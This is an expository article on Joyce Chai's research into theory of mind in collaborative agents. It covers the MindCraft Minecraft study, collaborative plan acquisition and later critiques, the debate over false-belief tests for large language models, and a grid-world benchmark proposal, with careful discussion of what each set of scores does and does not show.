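# Joyce Chai's research on theory of mind in language agents

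## What is theory of mind, and what did MindCraft show about how partners form it?

Joyce Chai is a computer scientist at the University of Michigan whose research group studies whether machines can work out what a partner believes, knows and intends while the two carry out a task together. Psychologists call the ability to attribute such mental states to oneself and others theory of mind. People use it constantly when they cooperate. For example, someone helping to carry a sofa down a staircase has to judge whether the person walking backwards knows about a missing step, and decide whether to warn them. In a 2021 project called MindCraft, Chai's group studied theory of mind in pairs of people playing a modified version of the video game Minecraft. The group later turned to language agents, which are programs that use a large language model to act in an environment as well as to write.

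### Theory of mind, false belief and common ground

The term "theory of mind" goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who applied it to any creature that attributes mental states to itself and others. They called this a theory because mental states can't be observed directly, but can be inferred and used to predict behaviour. Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched videotapes of a person struggling to get bananas, such as ones hanging out of reach from the ceiling, and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah believed that the person wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They conceded that this first experiment could not settle the matter, because an animal with experience of similar problems might pick the picture that completes a familiar sequence.

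The false-belief test addresses a related difficulty, which is that a child can sometimes answer correctly without thinking about anyone's mind. Leslie (2000) retells the best-known version, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. A child who has followed the story is then asked to predict where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, since Sally did not see the move. If Anne had left the marble alone, the child could have answered correctly just by naming its location. Because she moved it, a child who relies only on their own knowledge will choose the box, and has to consider what Sally believes to choose the basket.

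Partners in a task are part of the situation they reason about, unlike a child taking this test, and they also have to keep track of what they share. In *Common ground*, a chapter of *Using Language*, Clark (1996) defines the common ground of two people as the sum of their mutual, common or joint knowledge, beliefs and suppositions. He argues that each piece of common ground needs a basis. In his example, he imagines himself and his son on a beach, looking at a conch shell. The scene is the basis because both are aware of it, and it indicates to each of them that the other is aware of it too and that there is a shell between them.

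Holding the same belief is therefore not enough. Suppose a father and son both think they have agreed that the father will be home at six. The father thinks so because of a note his son never read, and the son because of a note his father never got. Clark concludes that neither is justified in thinking so. People can also be wrong about what they share. The father may think they both take the shell for a snail shell while the son thinks they both take it for a conch, and neither will notice until one of them mentions "the snail shell".

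### From robots to Minecraft

Chai came to theory of mind from work on dialogue with robots, where hidden misunderstandings of this sort are common. She was a professor at Michigan State University before she moved to the University of Michigan in 2019, according to the Automotive Research Center's profile *Joyce Chai*. On her university page, *Joyce Y. Chai*, she says she is fascinated by how physical experience and social interaction shape the way people learn and use language.

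In a 2014 experiment, reported in *Collaborative Effort towards Common Ground in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue*, Chai, She and colleagues had people teach a robot the names of objects in front of it. ("Situated" means that the speakers interact within an environment rather than read a description of it.) They made between 10% and 90% of the objects unrecognisable to the robot. In one condition, the robot only accepted or rejected what the person told it, with replies such as "Got it". In the other, it also described what it had perceived, as in "Sure, the orange bottle is Eric". Replies without a description could lead people to believe that the robot had understood them when it had not.

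In a second line of work, on explanation, *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which Chai co-authored, presents a system that explains an image classifier's decisions through a dialogue with the user. At each turn, the system estimates what the user already understands about the classifier and picks the next explanation accordingly. Suppose the classifier has labelled a picture "Woman". If the user trusts it to recognise people but doubts that it can tell women from men, the system shows the features that separate Woman from Man. If the user doubts that it can recognise a person at all, the system shows the features that separate Woman from Deer. Akula and colleagues treated theory of mind as the problem of learning which explanation would be useful to whom. They considered this simpler than reconstructing the true state of a human mind, which they called a grand challenge for AI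 and explicitly did not attempt.

MindCraft studied mental states directly by asking people what they believed while they were playing. The practical aim was robotics. *Collaborative Task Planning and Learning through Language Communication in a Human-Robot Team* (Chai, 2022) lists the game under a project on robots that plan tasks with people. The intended uses include manufacturing and search and rescue.

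### The game and its paired questions

In *MindCraft*, Bara, CH-Wang and Chai (2021) placed two people in the same block world and gave them the joint goal of making a particular material, such as an Emerald Block. Players could make materials by mining or combining. To mine, a player hit a certain block and got a block of another type, and could do this as often as they liked. To combine, a player stacked two specific blocks, which vanished and left a single block of a new type. Reaching the goal took 7 to 11 such steps.

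In the standard game, neither player could complete the task alone. Each received a recipe diagram with some of the links missing. In Bara and colleagues' example, Player A knows how to make Yellow Wool but not what it is for. Player B doesn't know how to make it but knows that it goes into Cobblestone, which goes into the Emerald Block. Players could move a block only by hitting it with the right tool, and tools were assigned at random, so a player might know how to do a step but be unable to do it. Each player had a first-person view of the world, and they could communicate only through the in-game text chat.

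Many earlier experiments on situated dialogue assigned one person to lead and the other to follow. MindCraft didn't assign these roles, and players worked them out in different ways. In one game, one player dictated nearly every step to the other. In another, Player 1 asked for the recipe for Soul Sand, and Player 2 replied that they themselves lacked the recipe for Black Wool, one of Soul Sand's ingredients. The two finished quickly after that exchange.

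Every 75 seconds the game paused until both players had answered three questions: whether one of the players had made a certain material (task status), whether one of them knew how to make it (task knowledge), and what one of them was making at that moment (current task). The questions came in pairs. Player B would read "Has the other player made Blue Wool until now?" while Player A read "Have you created Blue Wool?" Suppose A made the wool two minutes ago and answers yes. If B saw this, or A mentioned it in the chat, B also answers yes, and the pair counts as an agreement. If B was looking the other way and answers no, the pair counts as a disagreement, and B has a false belief about what A has done.

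Bara and colleagues measured common ground by the agreement between paired answers. A major strength of this method is that the players themselves answer during the game, whereas most earlier studies relied on outside annotators who attributed mental states to people afterwards. But the measure captures only how accurate one player's picture of the other is, which is much weaker than Clark's notion of common ground. Matching answers show that B is right about A, but not that A knows this or that both rely on the same basis. B may also have guessed correctly, since the only choices are "yes", "maybe" and "no".

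### What the players did

The data cover 100 games by 29 participants, with 2,091 dialogue exchanges and a little over twelve hours of play. An average game lasted 7 minutes and 23 seconds and contained about four rounds of questions.

In a pilot of 32 games, Bara and colleagues varied what the players had in common. Eight games fell to each of four arrangements.

| Tools | Recipe | Mean exchanges per game | Agreement on task status | Agreement on task knowledge | Agreement on current task |
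|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 10 | 71% | 53% | 18% |
| Same | Different | 15 | 65% | 73% | 23% |
| Different | Same | 22 | 78% | 59% | 44% |
| Different | Different | 28 | 65% | 38% | 31% |

Players who shared everything averaged 10 exchanges, and players who shared neither tools nor recipe averaged 28. Players talked more when their tools differed than when their recipes did, perhaps because a player can pass on a recipe in one message but needs the partner's help each time a missing tool is required. The number of exchanges varied widely within each group (the standard deviation in the last row was 22), so the order of the two middle rows is less certain than the difference between the first and last.

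The agreement figures only partly support Bara and colleagues' report that players disagreed most when they shared neither tools nor recipe. Those players did agree least about task knowledge, but on task status they tied with players who differed only in their recipes, and on the current task the players who shared everything agreed least. The figures also need caution because they rest on very few answers. The percentages match counts of 17 question pairs per type in the table's first row and 26 or 27 in the others. The rise from 23% to 31% on the current task amounts to two question pairs, though the researchers attributed it to players asking for help more and so being more aware of each other.

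Bara and colleagues divided each of the 100 games into ten equal parts and measured how often the players' beliefs agreed in each part. Agreement on task status stayed near 80% throughout, while agreement on task knowledge rose as the game went on. Agreement on the current task rose from about 12% to over 60%. Their explanation is that players can see what has been built, but have to learn over time what a partner knows and is trying to do.

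This is plausible, but the structure of the game probably contributes. The question about the current task had 21 possible answers and the other two had three, so lucky matches are much rarer on it. Players also have less left to make towards the end of a game. Two players who are one step from an Emerald Block can each guess that the other is working on it, even if they understand each other no better than before. The data do not distinguish better understanding from having fewer options left.

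Bara and colleagues also counted the chat exchanges in the 75 seconds before and after each question. When players disagreed about the current task, they had talked significantly less beforehand than when they agreed. Agreement about task knowledge was not linked to how much they talked. Players who agreed about task status talked more afterwards, apparently to work out the next part of the plan. Talking may have helped players know what their partners were doing, but pairs who were already coordinating well may also have chatted more.

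### Predicting a partner's answers

The researchers then replaced one player with a computer model. At each pause, the model had to predict the other player's answer, and the researchers checked its prediction against that player's actual answer.

The model received up to three inputs: the chat, the first-person video at one frame per second, and the partial recipe of the player whose place it took. It never received the partner's recipe. A separate neural network turned each input into a list of numbers; for the chat, this was BERT, a language model that predates today's chatbots. Another network combined these lists over time. For this step, Bara and colleagues tried both a recurrent network (an LSTM), which updates a running memory second by second, and a transformer, which can draw directly on any earlier moment of the game. Neither had access to anything after the question. A final layer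 picked the answer. The researchers trained the models on 60% of the games, used 20% for checks during development (validation), and kept 20% for the final test.

They scored the predictions with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right. Recall is the share of the true "yes" cases that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

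F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

MindCraft's scores average the F1 for each answer, weighted by how often it is the true answer. For example, if a partner's true answers to 20 questions are 8 yes, 10 no and 2 maybe, a model might answer "yes" ten times and be right six times. Its precision for "yes" is 6/10 = 0.60, its recall is 6/8 = 0.75, and its F1 is 0.90/1.35, or about 0.67. If it answers "no" the other ten times and is right seven times, its precision, recall and F1 for "no" are all 0.70. It never answers "maybe", so its F1 for that answer is 0. Its overall score is (8 × 0.67 + 10 × 0.70 + 2 × 0) / 20, or about 0.62.

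The next table gives the score of the better of the two networks for each kind of input. The human scores come from *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (Bara, Ma and colleagues, 2023), which used MindCraft to study predicting the missing parts of a plan. That paper credits the scores to the 2021 study and reports them on a 100-point scale, as 67, 58 and 46.

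| Question | Chat only | Video only | Chat and video | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task status | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Task knowledge | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Current task | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.46 |

People were far from perfect at this themselves, and the models came within nine points of them on task knowledge. On the current task, however, the best model scored only 0.09, and picking at random among 21 materials would be right about 5% of the time. Human agreement on this question rose steeply during a game, while the model's rate of correct predictions stayed low and roughly flat.

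These are small networks from 2021, trained on some 60 games, and their scores are now only of historical interest as a measure of what machines can do. The scores are also unstable. On task knowledge, the recurrent network with chat scored 0.69 on the validation games and 0.49 on the test games, a gap many times larger than any difference between chat and video on the same question. The test set held about 20 games with around four rounds of questions each, so a few unusual games could move the result.

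### Did the environment matter more than language?

Bara and colleagues concluded from these experiments that language is important for inferring a partner's state of mind, but that the shared environment and the activities partners perceive in it play a greater role. The scores give this limited support, because video alone was clearly better only on task status. The best chat model and the best video model differ by 0.001 on task knowledge and by 0.004 on the current task, well inside the margins of error.

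Even on task status, video had an advantage over chat in only one of the two networks. The transformer scored 0.54 with video and 0.40 with chat, while the recurrent network scored 0.45 with either. The researchers suggest that the transformer, unlike the recurrent network, could connect a question with an event much earlier in the game. That may well be right, and it would mean that the result depends as much on the network's memory as on the value of video.

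Task status is also the question least related to theory of mind. Whether a partner has made Blue Wool is a fact about the world, so a model that detects the wool being made can answer without representing anyone's beliefs. Unsurprisingly, video helps with this. Seeing the environment gave no measurable advantage on the other two questions, which concern what a partner knows and what a partner is trying to do.

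The transformer's score on task status fell from 0.54 with video to 0.44 with both video and chat. The 2023 study found an even larger drop in its own baseline, from 53.7 points to 32.7. The models given chat still had all the video, so they must have failed to use the chat properly. One reason is that messages were sparse. A typical game had about 21 exchanges spread over more than 400 seconds, and the chat input was a row of zeros at every second without a message. A low score for chat is therefore weak evidence that the players' messages contained little useful information.

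Every model in the 2021 results also had the player's own recipe, and Bara and colleagues give no score for a model with the recipe alone. The equal scores on task knowledge could therefore mean either that chat and video are equally informative or that neither added much to what the recipe already revealed.

The players' behaviour suggests the opposite about the question they found hardest, which concerned the current task. Players came to agree about that task after they had talked, and Bara and colleagues noted that it is difficult to infer a partner's goal from a few actions when one's own plan has gaps. They suggested that an agent might do better to ask its partner outright. Their models could not ask, since they only predicted answers from the record of a game that two people had played.

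## Does modelling a partner's mind help an agent complete a shared plan?

The first MindCraft models predicted what a partner believed but did not use those predictions. In 2023, Bara and colleagues asked whether such predictions help a player who has a recipe diagram with gaps and needs to work out the complete plan. They called this problem collaborative plan acquisition.

### A plan with missing links

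Bara and colleagues represent the complete recipe, or joint plan, as a graph P = (V, E). V is the set of sub-goals, which in this game are materials to make, and E is the set of links between them. A link from Yellow Wool to Cobblestone means Cobblestone requires Yellow Wool.

Player i starts with a partial plan that contains all the materials in V but only some of the links, E_i. The remaining links, E \ E_i, are the player's missing knowledge. The researchers assume that the two partial plans together contain every link, so the players can always complete the plan by talking.

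A model takes the place of one player and has to predict which links its own plan lacks and which of its own links the partner's plan lacks. Suppose a plan has 10 materials and the player knows 6 links. In principle, a link can run from any material to any material, which gives 10 × 10 = 100 possibilities. Excluding the 6 known links leaves 94 candidates for the player's own missing links. The partner's missing links have only 6 candidates, because the player chooses among links it already has.

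The researchers checked both predictions against the diagrams the players received at the start, not against what the players believed at the time. Suppose player A explains the Cobblestone recipe to player B in the third minute. B now knows it, but the answer counted as correct at the end of the game is still that B lacks it. A model can therefore do well by reconstructing B's diagram, without tracking what B has learned since.

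### Labelling what each message is for

The researchers added 60 games to the original 100. Seven annotators then labelled the chat messages with dialogue moves, which describe what a message is meant to do. The 35 types included questions about a recipe, admissions that the player did not know something, greetings, apologies and agreement. Many labels also included details, such as the block and its two ingredients when a player stated a recipe. All seven annotators labelled the same eighth of the data, and their agreement on it was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.807, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

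Training had three stages. The researchers first trained a network to predict the partner's dialogue moves. They froze it, so that later training could not change it, and passed its internal output to three more networks. These predicted the partner's answers to MindCraft's questions about what the partner had made, knew how to make and was making now. The researchers then froze these three networks too and passed their internal outputs to a final network, which predicted the missing links. A baseline model predicted the missing links directly from the chat, video and partial plan.

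Dialogue moves improved the predictions on all three MindCraft questions. The table gives the best F1 scores, out of 100. Its last column shows the score for always giving the most common answer, taken from Thewes (2024), *Multimodal LLM for Theory of Mind Modeling in Collaborative Tasks*, a master's thesis at the University of Stuttgart.

| Question | Without dialogue moves | With dialogue moves | Human | Most common answer |
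|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task status | 53.7 | 59.3 | 67 | 35.0 |
| Task knowledge | 49.4 | 57.6 | 58 | 54.1 |
| Current task | 6.6 | 14.9 | 46 | 5.3 |

Bara and colleagues point out that their model approached human performance on task knowledge, but people scored only about four points above the 54.1 that a program gets by answering "yes" every time. This comparison is approximate because the human score comes from the original 100 games, while Thewes used test games from the larger set. The model without dialogue moves scored below 54.1. On the current task, the score of 14.9 came from a model that had only the dialogue moves, and models that also had chat or video scored slightly lower.

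It is unclear how much of this gain a machine could achieve by itself. The main text of the 2023 study describes the extra input as the output of the network that predicts moves, but the appendix describes it as coded labels with slots for materials and tools. If those labels came from the annotators, the model received a version of the chat in which people had already turned a misspelt message into a recipe with named ingredients.

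### What the mental-state features added

The next table shows how well the models predicted missing links when the researchers added different features to the baseline.

| Features added | Own missing links | Partner's missing links |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 71.3 |
| Dialogue moves | 16.7 | 71.4 |
| Task status | 20.4 | 72.5 |
| Task knowledge | 19.0 | 74.4 |
| Current task | 21.0 | 74.5 |
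| Current task and dialogue moves | 19.8 | 75.0 |
| All four | 17.4 | 73.5 |

The best models gained about four points on each task. Bara and colleagues concluded that explicitly modelling the partner's dialogue moves and mental states gives better and more stable results. They also wrote that every combination of features improved the prediction of the partner's missing links. But in their appendix, dialogue moves alone made essentially no difference, and dialogue moves combined with task status scored 71.3, the same as the baseline.

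Adding all four features gave smaller gains than adding the current task alone. One likely reason is that the dataset was small. It had about 160 games, each with one complete plan to predict, so every extra input made the network more likely to overfit the training games.

The researchers also had the models predict the partner's missing links repeatedly during a game. They counted how often each model changed its prediction about a link, and added up the changes in its confidence. Models with the extra features changed less and were also more accurate as the game went on. An agent that acts on its predictions would be confusing to work with if it kept reversing them. But this test favours models that never change their predictions, because the correct answer is fixed from the start. In a real game, the partner learns whenever someone explains a recipe, and a good model should then revise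 its prediction.

### Telling and asking

The largest difference in these results is between the two tasks. The baseline scored 71.3 on the partner's missing links and 17.0 on its own. Bara and colleagues therefore advise that an agent work out what its partner lacks and tell them, and ask the partner about its own gaps. If both do this, each gets its missing links from whoever can identify them more easily.

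They attributed the low scores on a player's own missing links to the large number of possible links. A worked example suggests that the number of candidates could account for the whole gap between these scores and those on the partner's missing links. Suppose the plan with 10 materials has 10 links, and players A and B each know 6 of them, with 2 in common. Each then lacks 4. A program that answers "missing" for every candidate has a recall of 1 in both cases. On A's own links, it finds all 4 but also names 90 wrong ones, so its precision is 4/94 and its F1 score is 8 out of 100. On B's links, the candidates are the 6 that A knows, so its precision is 4/6 and its F1 score is 80. This gap is larger than the baseline's, even though the program has learned nothing about B.

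These proportions are realistic. In a game that Thewes prints, the plan has five recipes with two ingredients each. Each player knows three of the recipes, including one that both know. Averages over all the games may differ. Bara and colleagues give no score for a program of this kind. Without that score, it is hard to tell how much of the 71.3 comes from anything the model worked out about the partner.

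The advice still holds, because a real agent faces the same imbalance. It can look through its own recipes but not the ones it never had, so it has reason to share what it knows and ask for what it lacks, whether or not it models anyone's mind. With a plan this small, it could send all 6 links in one message. Predicting what the partner lacks becomes worthwhile when the plan is too long to send in full, or when interruptions would disrupt the partner's work.

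The 2023 models, like those from 2021, could only make predictions, so the advice went untested. Chai's group later let language-model agents ask for and share information in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025). Bara and colleagues expected people to confirm, repeat and correct themselves more when talking to a machine, and left open how to adapt the models to such conversations. They also assumed that the players share a goal and that only one plan leads to it.

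### Do the features represent mental states?

In 2024, Matteo Bortoletto of the University of Stuttgart and colleagues challenged the main conclusion in *Limits of Theory of Mind Modelling in Dialogue-Based Collaborative Plan Acquisition*. They changed the method by representing plans as graphs and by using the task's constraints on which links are possible. The 2023 models had read plans with a recurrent network, which is designed for sequences.

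Such constraints rule out most of the candidates in the example above. In MindCraft, a combined block has exactly two ingredients, so no further link can point to the three materials whose recipes A already knows. This leaves 7 × 10 = 70 candidates instead of 94. No material is an ingredient of itself, which leaves 63. Players get five of the remaining materials by mining, and according to Thewes, no one's plan is ever missing the links for mining. Only two materials then lack a recipe, and each has nine possible ingredients, so 18 candidates remain. The program that always answers "missing" now scores 36 on A's own links instead of 8, still without any information about B.

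With both changes, Bortoletto and colleagues roughly doubled the score for predicting one's own missing knowledge, but the theory-of-mind features helped less. The features also helped less when the team re-evaluated the existing baseline methods. After comparing several models with and without the features, the team concluded that the features probably reflect patterns in the data and have no visible connection to theory of mind.

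The 2023 results give some support to this reading. The current-task features were among the most helpful for predicting missing links, yet the networks that produced them were poor at predicting the current task. The best scored 14.9, against 46 for people. Such a network may still have narrowed 21 materials down to a few plausible ones. But it could also have learned regularities in training that are unrelated to intentions, such as which materials tend to come late in a plan. These regularities would help a model that represents the plan badly but would be redundant in one that represents it well.

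However, the features may still carry information about the partner even if their benefit shrinks. The better model could already infer the partner's state from the chat, which would make an explicit feature for it redundant. A useful control would add features from an equally large network trained on something unrelated to the partner. If those helped just as much, the case against the theory-of-mind explanation would be strong. The criticism does undermine the claim that an agent needs a separate model of its partner's mind to do well on this task.

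### A language model on the same games

Thewes, whose thesis Bortoletto supervised, tried a more general approach, training Mistral 7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, to answer the MindCraft questions and the plan questions in words. Each set of questions had separate training. The model received the player's recipes, the chat and, in some versions, the video, but no dialogue moves or mental-state features. However, Thewes used the annotators' labels to remove irrelevant messages from the chat.

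The table gives the scores Thewes reports for models with plan, chat and video. The figures for the 2023 model differ from those in the original study, so they are best compared only with the other rows.

| Model | Task status | Task knowledge | Current task | Own missing links | Partner's missing links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bara and colleagues | 45.2 | 50.2 | 10.5 | 28.4 | 66.8 |
| Bortoletto and colleagues | 58.9 | 57.5 | 12.1 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
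| Thewes | 64.8 | 58.8 | 32.6 | 75.6 | 78.8 |
| Human | 67.0 | 58.0 | 46.0 | – | – |

The model of Bortoletto and colleagues was much better than the 2023 model at predicting a player's own missing links but ten points worse at predicting the partner's. It scored slightly higher on the player's own links than on the partner's. The language model did well on both, with scores three points apart. The claim that a partner's missing knowledge is much easier to predict therefore holds for the 2023 models but not for the task in general.

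The language model probably succeeds at identifying its own missing links in large part because it is asked at the end of the game, when the players have often stated the missing recipes outright. In the game that Thewes prints, one player lacks the recipes for Red Wool and Orange Wool, and the other types both into the chat ("blue + red is orange"). A model only has to pick out recipes in the chat that are absent from its own list, which takes reading comprehension but little or no theory of mind.

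To test whether the video mattered, Thewes also replaced it with random noise. The scores on the three MindCraft questions stayed the same, within the margins of error. Thewes suspects that this was because of how the system sampled the video, since only a few frames in a game show anything relevant. The language model reached these scores without using the shared environment, but the result doesn't show that the environment is unimportant.

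In another test, Thewes gave the plan questions to the model trained on the three MindCraft questions, without further training. It scored 8.6 on the partner's missing links and 1.6 on its own, no better than the untrained model's 11.0 and 1.6. Thewes took this as a sign that explicit practice with mental states doesn't help with plans. The test is weak because the untrained model often ignored the answer format and named recipes that were not missing, which kept its scores very low. Bara and colleagues instead trained their models on the plan task after adding the mental-state features.

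Thewes argues that Mistral already had basic theory-of-mind abilities, and that training mainly taught it what the questions required. The evidence is a test in which Thewes gave the untrained model one worked example before it answered and corrected the format of its answers by hand. Its score rose from 35.6 with no example to 61.9 on task status, and from 31.9 to 50.2 on task knowledge.

The improvement on task knowledge may not reflect any ability, since the example's correct answer was "yes" and a model that always copied it would score 54.1. Copying can't explain the improvement on task status, where giving the same answer every time scores only 35.0, but that question has the least to do with theory of mind. On the current-task question, the example made almost no difference (16.2 without it and 16.4 with it). Training on text alone raised that score to 31.0, still well below the human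 score of 46. Mistral 7B was a small model even in 2024, so the remaining gap is weak evidence about current systems.

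## How should theory of mind be tested in large language models?

Thewes's view that Mistral 7B already had basic theory-of-mind abilities is part of a dispute that began in early 2023. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave several models 40 false-belief tasks of the kind psychologists use with children. An early version of GPT-3 solved about 40% of them, GPT-3.5 90% and GPT-4 95%. Kosinski suggested that the ability may have emerged as a by-product of the models' improving language skills.

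### Small changes to familiar stories

Half of the tasks followed the Sally-Anne plot, and the other half involved containers with misleading labels. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", can't see inside it, and reads the label. GPT-3.5 completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", with 99% probability.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the story so that Sam no longer had a good reason to believe the label. GPT-3.5 still completed the sentence with "chocolate" every time.

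| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend, whom Sam believes, told her the bag holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

Irrelevant details could also change the answer. Ullman at first reported that, with the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 also gave a wrong completion for another sentence, "She loves eating". He later traced this error to an extra space in the prompt. Without the space, the model correctly answered "popcorn".

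Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average score. If a machine gets 100 multiplications like 5 × 5 right but fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers, and an average of 99% would hide this. Kosinski had argued that either the tests are valid and language models have theory of mind, or psychologists need to rethink the tests for people too. Ullman replied that a test can be good evidence about people but poor evidence about a machine, because we can take into account how each is likely to arrive at its answers.

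The failures are open to interpretation as well. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story step by step. They found that models often missed a piece of common sense, namely that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. A model might lack that inference and still reason well about beliefs once it has established what a person saw. This can't explain every error, though. In another of Ullman's stories, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box, and GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to Mark himself thinking that the cat is in the basket. (The story does confuse matters by adding that Mark doesn't know what happened while he was away.)

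Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, tested 15 models on six sets of tasks and wrote many more altered stories. GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly on Kosinski's original Sally-Anne stories, but 0% when the containers were transparent or when the object lay on a container instead of in it. An older model scored 66.7% and 71.4% on these two changes, respectively. Shapira and colleagues suggest that training to follow instructions may lead newer models to treat every detail as important, including a false label. The zeros may exaggerate the problem, because each kind of change had only about 13 stories on average and GPT-4 sometimes gave unusable replies such as "both".

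Kosinski then made the test much stricter. In the published version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), each task had a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task. GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 20%, while GPT-4 still solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

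The fall shows how much the missing controls had inflated the first result. Every character in the original stories held a false belief, so a program that always named the label or the object's first location would have answered every belief question correctly. Such a program fails the stricter test, so GPT-4's 75% is much harder to dismiss.

### Three complaints about existing tests

Ma, Sansom and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind*, a position paper from Chai's group, argued that existing tests could not settle this dispute. Most tests covered only a few mental states, so a good score could lead people to overstate what a model can do. Contamination was also likely, because models learn from internet text that may include the psychology papers and their stories. Outsiders can't check this because developers keep the training data private. Models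 could also use shortcuts, surface patterns that lead to the right answer without theory of mind.

Contamination and shortcuts need different remedies. A model can't recall the answer to a story written after it was trained, so Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write the later tasks by hand, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. But a model can still use a shortcut if the new stories keep the old plot.

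To describe what a complete test would cover, Ma and colleagues adopted Abilities in Theory of Mind Space (ATOMS), a taxonomy that Beaudoin and colleagues published in 2020. It has seven categories:

- Beliefs are what someone takes to be true. Sally thinks her marble is in the basket.
- Intentions are choices someone has committed to. A man who picks up his car keys is about to drive somewhere.
- Desires are what someone wants, whether or not they act on it. A guest may want another slice of cake and not take one.
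- Emotions include hidden ones. A child may smile at a disappointing present.
- Knowledge includes its absence. A first-time visitor doesn't know where the cups are.
- Percepts are what someone can see, hear or otherwise sense. A person across the table can't see the front of your cards.
- Non-literal communication covers sarcasm, lies, humour and social gaffes. "Lovely weather", said in a storm, is a complaint.

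The taxonomy comes from studies of children up to age five, so it covers only early forms of these abilities, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

Ma and colleagues then sorted 21 benchmarks by the mental states each covers and by the model's role. Beliefs and intentions were the most common mental states. In most benchmarks the model was a passive observer, often of a written story, and they counted only three in which it was an active participant. One was SymmToM, in which artificial agents learn by trial and error in a grid world. The others were MindCraft and collaborative plan acquisition, both from Chai's group.

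This count includes both of the group's own studies, even though the models in them only made predictions. If an active participant has to be able to act, only SymmToM qualifies.

### The case for situated tests

Ma and colleagues proposed treating the model as an agent that interacts with others in a physical environment. They noted that psychologists already test people this way, by having them respond to events around them, whereas a language model usually gets a summary of the events.

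They expected such tests to cover more abilities, including coordination and noticing that a partner sees something different. In a written story, a sentence such as "Sally did not see Anne move it" states much of what a model would otherwise have to notice. They also expected less contamination, because researchers can build worlds that are unlikely to appear in any training text. Randomizing the rooms, objects and movements also leaves a model fewer patterns to exploit. They conceded that shortcuts can remain, since other researchers had found them in grid worlds that were carelessly designed or not random enough.

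However, most of the protection against contamination and shortcuts comes from generating new items at random, which is also possible with written stories. The distinctive advantage of a situated test is that the model can take part, and must then decide where to look, what to ask and whom to tell.

### Ten tasks in a grid world

As a proof of concept, Ma and colleagues built ten tasks of 100 items each in MiniGrid, a simple two-dimensional world of rooms, doors and coloured objects. Nine cover the ATOMS categories, and the tenth, a reality check, tests whether a model can follow movements on the grid at all.

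| Task | What happens | Question for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reality check | An agent moves among objects | Which of two objects is it closer to at the end? |
| Short-term intention | It heads for one of two objects | Will it turn left, turn right or go forward next? |
| Long-term intention | It fetches a key, goes through a door and walks to an object | Which of these steps is it on? |
| Desire | It picks up three objects in a world with two types | Which type does it prefer, if either? |
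| Percepts | It finds its way to a goal in another room | Can it see only nearby cells, or everything? |
| First-order belief | A ball moves while one agent is away | Where does that agent think the ball is? |
| Second-order belief | The agent later finds the ball unobserved | Where does the other agent think it believes the ball is? |
| Non-literal communication | An agent says it visited an object | Is it telling the truth? |
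| Knowledge | It searches for an object or goes straight to it | Did it know where the object was? |
| Emotions | One agent pushes another into a lake | How does a third agent feel about this? |

The first-order belief task recreates the Sally-Anne plot with two agents, Red and Green, in a main room with three side rooms. Green puts a ball in Room 2 while Red watches. Red goes into Room 1 and shuts the door, and Green moves the ball to Room 3. The model then gets two maps, one with the ball in Room 2 and one with it in Room 3. To answer correctly, it has to pick the Room 2 map, which matches Red's belief.

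In the second-order version, Green then goes into Room 2 and shuts the door. Red comes out and finds the ball in Room 3. Green didn't see this, so Green still thinks Red believes the ball is in Room 2. The researchers also varied who saw what, so that the right answer would depend on each agent's view of events.

The researchers tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 without an example (zero-shot), with one worked example (one-shot), and with a prompt to reason step by step. On the reality check, GPT-4 scored 83% zero-shot and 95% one-shot. On long-term intention, it scored 91% and 96%. It was weaker at recognising preferences, limits on what an agent could see, missing knowledge and higher-order beliefs. Neither the worked example nor step-by-step reasoning helped consistently.

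The pilot falls well short of the situated test that Ma and colleagues call for. The model reads a map made of letters, a list of objects with their coordinates and a log of every action, then replies with a single letter. It never moves, looks or talks. Ma and colleagues criticised other benchmarks for turning the environment into text and making the model an observer, but their pilot does both. The pilot still gives more detail than most stories, which report only events such as "Sally entered the kitchen".

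Some tasks also appear to have shortcuts. In the long-term intention task, the steps always come in the same order, so a program could solve nearly every item by checking whether the log already contains "pickup" or "open". GPT-4's 96% is therefore weak evidence that it recognised intentions. The non-literal communication task only requires comparing the agent's claim with its path.

The failures are also hard to interpret. When given no example, GPT-4 got 17% of the reality-check items wrong, so some of its errors on other items may come from misreading the map. Other errors may come from ambiguous items. An agent that doesn't know where a ball is may try the right room first by luck, and its path then looks as if it had known. Human scores on the same items would show how often this matters.

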